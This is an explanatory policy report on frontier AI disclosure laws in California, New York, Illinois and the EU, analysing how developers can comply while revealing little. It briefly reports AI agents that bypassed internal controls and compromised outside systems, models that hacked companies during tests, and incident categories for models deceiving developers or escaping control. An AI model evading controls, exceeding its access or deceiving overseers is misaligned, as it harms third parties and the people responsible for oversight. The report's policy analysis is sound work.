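# Designing AI incident and capability disclosure rules that resist strategic drafting

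## What AI developers must disclose, and how a report can comply and say little

AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public, or a government office, how they judge the dangers of those models and what has gone wrong with them. California adopted the first such American law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. All of these laws apply to frontier developers, the few firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train general-purpose models with computing power above a legal threshold. A legal duty to give specified information to the public or to an authority is called a disclosure mandate.

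Legislators started with disclosure because AI changes so fast that a detailed safety rule may be outdated before it takes effect, and because companies hold most of the evidence about risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach, in which firms design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. This approach depends on what the disclosures contain, but a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the bill that the bill sets no particular standards for them. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the quality of the explanation is largely up to them.

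### Four duties

The American laws share most of their wording. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is typical. Its current text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over a billion dollars of damage. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the levels of capability at which a model could pose such a risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make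 up a trained model), and the risks of the developer's own use of its models. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within thirty days, with a justification. Because breaking a commitment in the framework is against the law, the developer's lawyers have a reason to word those commitments loosely.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report can be part of a system card, the document developers often publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If the developer's revenue is $500 million or less, the report need only give a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer can supply all seven without mentioning the model's risks. A developer with more revenue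 must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

Developers also run powerful models internally, sometimes long before release, so large developers send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. In California, they submit these summaries through a confidential portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

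Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which are roughly deaths, injuries or catastrophes that a model causes, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. On New York's reporting form, developers will give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. These items do not require them to state the cause, the number of earlier similar events or how long it took anyone to notice.

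Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares those two laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) extends the comparison to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table adds the European rules. The AI Act is binding, and developers can choose to sign and follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

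| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Frontier developers: over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Large ones also have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds; university research exempt | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
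| **Framework** | Large developers; public | Large developers; public | Large developers; public | To the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **Report at release** | All frontier developers, at or before release; public. Risk summaries from large ones only | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | To the AI Office, normally before release; public summary on the same condition |
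| **Internal-use summaries** | Large developers; every three months or on another reasonable schedule; to Cal OES; confidential | Large developers; every three months or on an agreed schedule; to an office in the Department of Financial Services; confidential | Large developers; every three months or on another reasonable schedule; to the state's emergency management agency; confidential | No separate periodic summary |
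| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, to Cal OES; confidential | Within 72 hours, to the same office; confidential | Within 72 hours, to the agency and the Attorney General; confidential | Without undue delay, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities; the Code allows 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; not public |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
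| **Applies from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |

In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties apply. The enacted Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps the 2028 start date for frameworks.

California's bill exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, and New York and Illinois have equivalent exemptions. The public instead gets a yearly state report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, first due in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Outside researchers can read a framework or a system card and complain that it is empty, but only a small state office can do the same for an incident report or an internal-use assessment.

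### Changes under way

Merken and Scarcella (2026) describe two voluntary disclosures in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty that required either company to disclose. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may not have to tell the public if there is no data breach, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers.

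On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom responded with the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order changed no reporting duty. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on four possible amendments to California's law:

- stationing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
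- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in a range of loss-of-control events, including the recent ones.

It also set deadlines in May and December 2027 for carrying out two new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, the governor was already asking, in the second and fourth items, whether the state could rely on unverified reports and whether the duty to report even covered the incidents in the news.

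The advice came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, that independent testing run through training, development and deployment, and that incident reporting expand (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom announced a further order for the following week to help agencies prepare for bills that four legislators had drafted (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to write "full incident reporting" into law.

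In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the Governor of California, lists the state's frontier AI rules among those threatened with pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that takes Congress or a court. New York completed its amendment and Illinois passed its law after the order. In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, which Latham & Watkins describe as setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of their own rules if its incident reporting is at least as strict. Illinois would also require equivalent audits.

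### Strategic drafting

Strategic drafting means choosing wording that lets a firm comply with a disclosure mandate while revealing little. It can happen when legislators or regulators settle the text of the rule, or when the firm writes its report.

At the first point, a firm looks for wording that will give it discretion later. A few words can be enough, as the clauses on internal-use summaries show. All three states set a default of one summary every three months. California also accepts another reasonable schedule "specified by the large frontier developer". Illinois uses the same phrase but adds words about the agency's agreement. In New York, the developer may only request a different schedule, and the office must agree to it. A Californian developer could therefore announce a yearly summary, even though most of it would be out of date because the technology changes so quickly. This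 would be legal unless someone persuaded a court that a year was unreasonable.

Other differences may matter less. California and Illinois require a firm's framework to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thought the change of verb might have no practical effect, or might at most suggest that New York requires working procedures rather than general description.

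A loose or narrow clause is poor evidence, on its own, that a firm asked for it. The amendment to New York's law defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* described this change as narrowing the group with the heavier duties. Firms outside the group benefited, but legislators might have written the same text to spare small companies or to match a neighbouring state's law.

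The second point is easier to show with an example. Suppose an imaginary developer tests a new model on 120 questions about repairing failed virology experiments, a skill that would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Its framework sets a threshold of 84 correct answers, with web search and ten attempts at each question; a model that reaches the threshold gets stronger safeguards before release. The developer could report the test like this:

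> We assessed the model for catastrophic biological risk in accordance with our frontier AI framework, using challenging questions written by experts. The results did not indicate that the model had reached our threshold. External evaluators contributed to the assessment. We have put in place safeguards appropriate to the model's capabilities.

Or it could report the same test like this:

> We asked the model 120 questions about failed virology experiments. It answered 49 correctly with one attempt and no web search, and 78 with search and ten attempts. Our previous model scored 46 and 61. Our threshold is 84, with search and ten attempts. The model refused 11 questions on every attempt, and we counted those as wrong. We did not test a version that does not refuse. An outside laboratory had access for four days and did not repeat this test. We kept the previous model's safeguards.

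Both versions contain what New York requires of a large developer: a summary of the assessment, the results, the role of outsiders and the other steps taken. Only the longer one lets a reader assess the risk. The model fell six answers short of the threshold and refused eleven questions. If someone got around the refusals and the model answered six of those questions correctly, it would reach the threshold. The comparison with the earlier model is also more worrying than it first looks, because the score rose by only three on single attempts but by seventeen under the conditions that count toward the threshold. If the next model improves by half as much, it will cross the threshold.

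The short version includes none of that, and would have read the same if the model had scored 20 or 83. This suggests judging any sentence in a safety report by how different the facts could have been without making it false. The longer version reveals no questions or answers and nothing that would help someone make a weapon, so the need for secrecy does not explain what the short version omits.

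### Lies, mistakes and secrets

Every sentence in the short report is true. If the developer had added that performance was "broadly in line with" its previous model, that claim would have been true of the single-attempt scores but false of the scores that determine whether the model reaches the threshold. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the firm makes them reasonably and in good faith, and an attorney general could argue that the added sentence violates this ban. The original four sentences are much harder to challenge because they tell the reader almost nothing and create no false belief. A ban on misleading statements, even with fines, therefore does little to prevent such reports.

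Honest errors need a different remedy. If the developer reported 78 because it marked the answers with a faulty key, better testing would fix the mistake, while more exact wording would only make it easier for somebody else to find.

Some information should stay secret. Publishing the virology questions with model answers could help people trying to cause the harm the test is meant to help prevent. The state laws let developers redact for such reasons, normally with a description of what kind of material is missing and why. But a firm that would struggle to justify redacting a score can instead write a vague sentence that leaves it out, and unlike a redaction, that sentence doesn't show readers that anything is missing.

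Outsiders will rarely be able to tell why the short report left the figures out. Whoever wrote it may have wanted to hide a close call, but may equally have followed a cautious lawyer's advice or copied the wording of last year's system card. A rule that punished only deliberate vagueness would therefore be very hard to enforce. It makes more sense to ask what wording in the rule would have required the figures regardless of the writer's intent.

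### Company filings and drug trials

The first year of frontier AI reporting is too short to show how firms will behave under these laws, but two other fields have much longer records.

American law has required publicly traded companies to report to investors since the 1930s. Their filings include accounts, descriptions of business risks and notices of important events. A central idea in this field is materiality, which means that a reasonable investor would think a fact important. Merken and Scarcella explain that under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyberattacks, a public company must disclose an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business within four business days of determining that the incident is material. AI legislators also had to decide when the deadline should start running. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an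 incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has, so a developer gains little by putting off the determination.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the drug company or other sponsor entered them in a public register before enrolling patients. A 2007 federal law also requires many sponsors to post their results. Researchers can therefore count the differences between a trial's registered plan and its published article, but no comparable archive exists for AI tests.

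The comparison with AI has weak places, and they pull in different directions.

Investors who dislike a vague filing can sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the price falls and puts pressure on managers. The people whom a catastrophic AI failure would hurt have nothing to sell, and New York and Illinois give them no right to sue under these laws. Some frontier developers have shareholders, but shareholders care about losses to the company, and a disaster could harm outsiders far more than it harms the company.

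A drug regulator can refuse to approve a product if the sponsor submits too little information, so the burden of being informative falls on the party that has the information. Under the three state laws, a developer publishes its transparency report before or at release, and no official has to find it adequate first, so a vague report does not delay the release. Europe is somewhat closer to drug regulation, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though it does not approve each one in advance. An AI developer has less to fear from an uninformative report than a listed company or a drug sponsor has. If strategic drafting is common in those fields, there is little reason to expect less of it in AI.

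The third weakness in the comparison with drug trials is that registration, the remedy used there, depends on a fixed protocol. The sponsor settles the drug, the dose, the patients and the main outcome before the first patient enrols, and the drug stays the same throughout the trial. An AI developer keeps changing its model after the first tests. It may retrain the model, attach new tools, alter the safeguards, or find a better way of drawing out what the model can do. State law calls for a new report when a change is substantial, but one of the ten topics in the framework is how the developer decides what counts as substantial. Some departures from a testing plan will be evasive, but others will improve the testing, and a rule that copied trial registration exactly would penalise a developer for replacing a bad test with a good one.

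## Why silence does not always give a firm away

According to a well-known economic argument, the vague virology report should have backfired. Readers would infer from the missing score that it was bad and treat the developer accordingly, so the developer would have done better to publish it. Economists call this unravelling, because each firm that discloses puts pressure on the next until none has a reason to stay silent. If it worked reliably for frontier developers, a disclosure mandate would add little. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gave the argument its standard form.

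### The argument and its premises

Suppose five firms sell products worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Buyers know these five values but not which firm has which, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, each gets the average, $6. The $10 firm can get more by publishing proof of its product's value, so it does. The four silent firms now average $5, so the $8 firm publishes too and the average falls to $4. The $6 firm publishes next, and then the $4 firm. Buyers who have followed the process pay the last silent firm $2, the same as if it had published.

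Grossman showed that the argument holds even without rival firms. His example is a monopolist selling boxes that could each hold from zero to a hundred apples. A seller who prints "at least six apples" on the box must have packed exactly six, because a seller with seven would have profited more by printing "at least seven." Grossman treats every disclosure as a set of possibilities that must include the truth. An exact figure is the smallest set and silence is the largest. Buyers assume the worst possibility in the set, so the seller gains nothing by making it bigger.

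This covers vague wording as well as silence. Given the short virology report, Grossman's reader would assume a score of 83, the worst below the threshold. The real score was 78, so the developer would have looked safer if it had published it. On this view strategic drafting defeats itself, provided that five premises hold:

- **The firm cannot lie.** It may be vague, but someone can check what it does say. Grossman notes that this takes detail. Nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because "best" has no fixed meaning.
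- **Disclosure is free.** Publishing costs the firm nothing, either directly or through what competitors learn.
- **Readers know that the firm has the information.** In Milgrom's version, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- **Readers draw the inference.** They ask why a firm would leave something out, and they answer correctly.
- **Readers agree on which news is bad, and the firm cares what they conclude.** In the example, a worse opinion means a lower price.

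The ban on materially false statements in New York and Illinois supports the first premise. The others are shakier.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia modelled costly disclosure in 1983, and Smith gives a simplified version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs c. Firms above some threshold T disclose, and readers value the silent ones at their average, T/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, every firm below 0.2 stays silent. A firm at 0.19, for example, would be left with 0.09 if it disclosed, but readers value it at 0.10 if it stays silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

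A reader in this model can't treat silence as proof of the worst, because some silent firms are only a little below the threshold and reasonably chose to save money.

Smith mentions a common criticism, that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the firm has to disclose. For frontier developers it probably does. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found checkable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. Publishing a warning lets outsiders defend themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software, but a rival also reads the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed hazard makes rushing riskier for the rival. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead and that the rival has more to gain by catching up. Advanced laboratories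 lose more when a rival chases them, so they stay silent more often, and the silent firms tend to be the ones with the most capable models.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the laboratory is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. A laboratory gains 2 from warning, and the cost of preparing a report is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Under Ding's formulas, advanced laboratories report 10% of their dangerous findings and the others report 15%, while the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises the benefit of warning to 3, the reporting rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, but the rival speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. The number of warnings rises by half, and the number of accelerations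 more than doubles. An official who counted the warnings and confirmed that each was accurate would see the increase in reporting but miss the increase in accelerations.

Requiring laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would increase racing even more. The rival could no longer assume that the most advanced laboratories were holding back, and with these numbers it would speed up after every warning. Ding also finds that adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce how often the rival responds to a public warning. This is an argument for keeping incident reports confidential, as the three state laws do.

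The model doesn't imply that warnings are harmful on balance. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to warn shows that it expects the protection to outweigh the extra racing. If it also receives outside rewards, it may warn for the money, so its willingness may no longer show this. The size of these effects in practice is unknown. Ding discusses Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

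OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation of that announcement "fear-based marketing". Fair or not, the remark points to a problem with assuming that readers agree on which news is bad. A high score on a test of hacking ability worries a safety official, but it may attract customers and investors. If a developer says nothing about such a test, its model might be dangerous or merely unimpressive. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news pleases investors but can also provoke another party into harming the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results, so silence could mean very good or very bad news.

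Firms also volunteer bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a more general explanation. If the private cost of disclosing varies unpredictably, and is sometimes a benefit, firms will systematically release some unfavourable news. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in 2026. The companies whose systems the models had entered might have gone public first, which would have made silence worse for the developers than disclosure. A developer that volunteers news of an incident with an outside victim may still keep quiet about one that nobody else could discover.

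### When readers cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose

Milgrom called the assumption that the buyer can detect any withholding extreme, and suggested relaxing it. Ronald Dye did so in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model in 1988. In their version, a firm only sometimes has evidence about its quality, and a firm with no evidence cannot prove that it has none.

Quality again runs from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, so the average is ½. The firm has evidence with probability p. If it has evidence, it discloses when its quality is at least t and stays silent otherwise. The silent firms are therefore a mixture:

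- firms without evidence, which are a share 1 − p of all firms and have an average quality of ½;
- firms with evidence of a quality below t, which are a share pt of all firms and have an average quality of t/2.

Readers cannot separate the two groups, so they value every silent firm at the average of the mixture:

value of silence = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A firm with evidence and a quality of exactly t does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so the value of silence must equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

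pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The threshold t is also the quality readers attribute to a silent firm. Substituting t back in shows that a share √(1 − p) of all firms stay silent, and that a share 1 − √(1 − p) of those are hiding something.

| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | Hides any quality below (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding evidence |
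|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Now let quality stand for how safe a model looks on a test of whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help, with 1 as the safest result. Readers believe that half of all developers have run the test. Suppose one developer ran it and got 0.10, another never ran it, and neither discloses anything. Readers put both models at 0.41. That estimate is right for silent developers on average, but it is far too generous to the first developer and slightly unfair to the second, because untested models average 0.50.

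If outsiders believe that 90% of developers have run the test, silence is much more suspicious. Even so, about a third of the silent developers have nothing to hide, so an official who accused them all of concealment would often be wrong. In the last row, where almost every developer has evidence, developers disclose nearly all of the results but hide the worst 9%. An investor with shares in many companies may be able to tolerate that, but a safety regulator needs those results to prevent a catastrophe.

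One remedy is to make developers state whether they ran the test, even if they need not publish the result. If a developer answers yes and gives no result, readers know that a result exists, and the pressure to disclose returns. Answering takes almost no effort and does not help an attacker. Smith suggests that Dye's model fits drug trials, where investors often cannot tell whether a company has results yet. Public trial registers work in much the same way as this remedy, because readers who find a trial there know that it should have an outcome. The drawback is that a developer expecting a bad result gains a reason not to run the test.

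### When readers do not draw the inference

In all of these models, readers think carefully about what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a number and chooses whether to reveal it, but cannot lie about it. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If the numbers ran from 1 to 5, unravelling would mean that senders reveal every number from 2 upwards and receivers guess 1 when the sender is silent.

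The senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", so players who repeatedly learn what was withheld may come to distrust silence. Readers of AI safety reports get little such feedback. If a system card leaves out a bad result, they may never find out, or may find out only after an accident. Professional analysts are probably warier than laboratory players, but they can hardly learn from omissions that nobody discovers.

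A small share of trusting readers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose every firm has evidence and disclosure is free, but a share n of readers assume that a silent firm is average, at ½. The rest correctly value silent firms at t/2, where t is the threshold below which firms stay silent. If the firm cares about the average opinion, the threshold solves n/2 + (1 − n)t/2 = t, which gives t = n/(1 + n). The bottom third of firms stay silent if half of readers are trusting, and the bottom 9% if one reader in ten is. The latter is about the same as in Dye's model when 99% of firms have evidence.

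Nutrition labelling in the United States provides a test outside the laboratory, because food companies could choose whether to label most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings using label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as unravelling would predict for the best products. But unravelling was incomplete. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and sales of the fattest fell significantly once they had to carry a label.

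That fall does not prove that shoppers were naive. Rational shoppers might have known that unlabelled dressings were fatty on average but not which were the worst, and they too would have switched when the labels appeared. Either way, the companies could disclose cheaply and credibly, yet voluntary labelling still left the worst products hidden among better ones.

The same could happen with AI products. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes an experiment on how hidden differences in AI quality affect a market. It notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks, under-report limitations and safety risks, and choose what goes into a voluntary model card. The experiment therefore includes a condition in which buyers see labels that are only partly informative. Such a label is harder to interpret than a missing one, because buyers have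 to notice what it leaves out.

### Does compulsory disclosure do better?

Even when unravelling fails, a mandate can fail to improve matters. Economists have argued over this mainly with data on American securities law. In a 1964 article, George Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the federal securities laws and found little sign that the later buyers had done better. His comparison is clearly weakened by how much the economy changed between the two periods. In 1973 George Benston studied the 1934 Act, which made listed companies publish more about their finances. He compared companies that had already been publishing their sales with companies that had not, and found no measurable benefit to investors. Both results are what one would expect if companies had already been telling investors most of what they wanted to know.

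Grossman added a theoretical objection to mandatory disclosure. Securities law requires the issuer of new shares to disclose every material fact. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue over a fact that the issuer left out and search its records for evidence. The issuer expects this and discloses an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant. Readers then have to pay to interpret it, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal quality. Grossman concluded that everyone would be better off without the mandate if disclosing the truly material facts were free. But he urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion because the argument fails when disclosure is costly.

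The best-known evidence in favour of a mandate comes from a later law. In 1964 Congress extended the rules for listed companies to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares companies newly under the rules with companies trading in the same years for which nothing had changed. Stigler had no such comparison. In the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, the over-the-counter companies most affected by the law had returns about 3.5 percentage points above what the usual statistical model of share prices would predict.

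The effect over the whole period was larger. In their 2005 working paper, Greenstone and colleagues estimated that the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to unaffected listed companies from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. In a short version for the magazine *Regulation*, they concluded that the benefits, as measured by share prices, substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

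This evidence is stronger than that of the earlier studies because the comparison is better, but it leaves open where the gains came from. According to the working paper, some unknown part may have been a transfer from company insiders to other shareholders. If managers had been enriching themselves and disclosure made that harder, outside shareholders would gain even if the company produced nothing more. Greenstone and colleagues lean towards a related explanation, that mandatory disclosure makes managers focus more on shareholder value.

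The study shows that compulsory disclosure can be worth having even in a market full of professional readers with money at stake. It can't show that the public would gain from AI reports, because share prices don't measure public safety. The newly covered companies also had to publish accounts, which readers can compare across companies. A duty to publish a summary whose contents the developer chooses would not ensure that readers could make such comparisons.

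A mandate should arguably concentrate on bad news, since firms volunteer most of the good. Smith cites a 2021 model by Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue in which firms can disclose more than the mandate requires. The best mandate in that model is "conservative", an accounting term for rules that lean towards reporting bad news. The duty to report critical safety incidents fits this description, but the duty to summarize risk assessments does not because it covers good and bad results alike.

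### What the firm can still choose

Dye (2013) models firms that have a legal duty to disclose material information but still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying. What they disclose depends partly on how the law defines "material", how large the damages are and how likely an omission is to be detected. If a vague report satisfies the law, an AI developer can withhold details without risking a violation.

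Such a report might be more misleading than no report. If a developer publishes nothing about biological risk, readers can notice the gap and question it, but the four sentences of the short virology report appear in a document with the right headings, filed on time under a state law. The reader in Grossman's model would still assume a score of 83, but the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting even when they were told nothing. Legislators who require a summary without specifying its contents may have given readers like these a reason to be less skeptical.

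Grossman says in a footnote that a specific question is enough when buyers need only a few particular facts, because a refusal to answer will count against the seller. A broad mandate appears useful when buyers have no idea what to ask. Readers of AI safety reports are somewhere in between. They know enough to ask for the score, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the threshold. If a rule listed those four items, any omission would be conspicuous. But readers cannot ask about a danger that only the developer has noticed, so they still depend on a broader duty to disclose.

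A rule that asks for specific results may still let the developer choose which ones to report. Milgrom analysed a seller who has N pieces of evidence and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable. Suppose a developer runs twenty safety tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 (1 is again the safest), and summarizes only the five best. Those five average about 0.86, while all twenty average 0.50. Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of evidence there are and assumes that none of the missing ones is better than the worst one reported, but someone reading a system card may not know that the other fifteen tests exist. Even if the rule requires all twenty results, the developer still decides which tests to run.

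## How firms influence the standards they report against

Developers can win discretion over their reports while legislators are still deciding what a report must contain. The American laws also build in some discretion by requiring each large developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why industries get favourable rules, which is usually called regulatory capture. Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires its own regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit, because the firms have far more reason to pay attention than anyone else. Suppose a clause would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $100 million in total to California's 40 million residents. Each developer has enough at stake to pay for a team of lobbyists, while a resident would lose only $2.50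 if the clause were dropped and so has little reason to read the bill.

To tell whether a change to a standard reflects capture or coincidence, one needs to know who asked for it, whether they asked before it was made, and what reason they gave.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to keep the results of their risk assessments, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The public would have seen redacted records, and the Attorney General could have requested the full versions. Pluribus News reported that Wiener softened the bill after industry feedback and that Anthropic then told the governor its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google,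 OpenAI and Meta still opposed it.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and might give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became dangerous. Its successor, SB 53, kept the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for developers with high revenue, although meeting his objection would have meant covering smaller models. It also dropped the ban on risky releases and, the San Francisco Public Press reported, the Attorney General's access to unredacted safety plans. His objection doesn't account for these changes. Pressure from the 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition might explain them, but the timing alone can't establish that.

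SB 53 was at its most demanding in July 2025. The table compares that version, including amendments Wiener had just accepted, with the version right before the final votes in September. The last column lists requests from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations. Their letter appears in the committee's July analysis, which is also titled *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 | Trade associations' request in July |
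|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes tests, thresholds and responses "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Allow "a level of generality" |
| Report at release | Results, the reasoning behind them, whether the model reached a threshold, limits of the tests, terms of outsiders' access | Summaries of assessments and results, and how far outsiders took part | Accept model cards, with only "a high-level summary" and any outside involvement |
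| Stolen or altered model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results | Rework the definitions; no request for an injury test |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury | As above |
| First time a model reaches a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable | None |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Harm from a single incident | Objected that the wording was contradictory and too broad |
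| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Broader grounds for redaction |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith | Ban only intentional or reckless ones |

Some changes added information. The September text included an explicit duty to comply with the framework, and it required a yearly review of the framework and a short release report from smaller frontier developers.

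The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the reduction in how much detail frameworks and release reports must contain. The trade associations asked for this change in July. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed simpler disclosure among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", and the associations thanked legislators in a new letter for changing "the level of detail required". Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, also attributed a move to less detailed disclosure partly to the industry.

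The associations argued that testing methods change, and that a developer should not become "beholden" to a safeguard it once published if a better one comes along. They also argued that detail can help attackers, and compared a full account of how a developer protects its model weights to a bank publishing the locations of its cameras. That is a good argument about security measures, but it hardly applies to whether a model reached a danger threshold or what the tests failed to cover. The July bill already let developers redact details for security. Legislators loosened the requirements on all ten topics when they could have loosened only the one on security.

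The record is much less complete for stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who has the weights can train away a model's safeguards. The July text would have required developers to tell the state about the theft within 15 days. The enacted text lets them wait until somebody is hurt, and that injury might come months later and be hard to trace to the theft.

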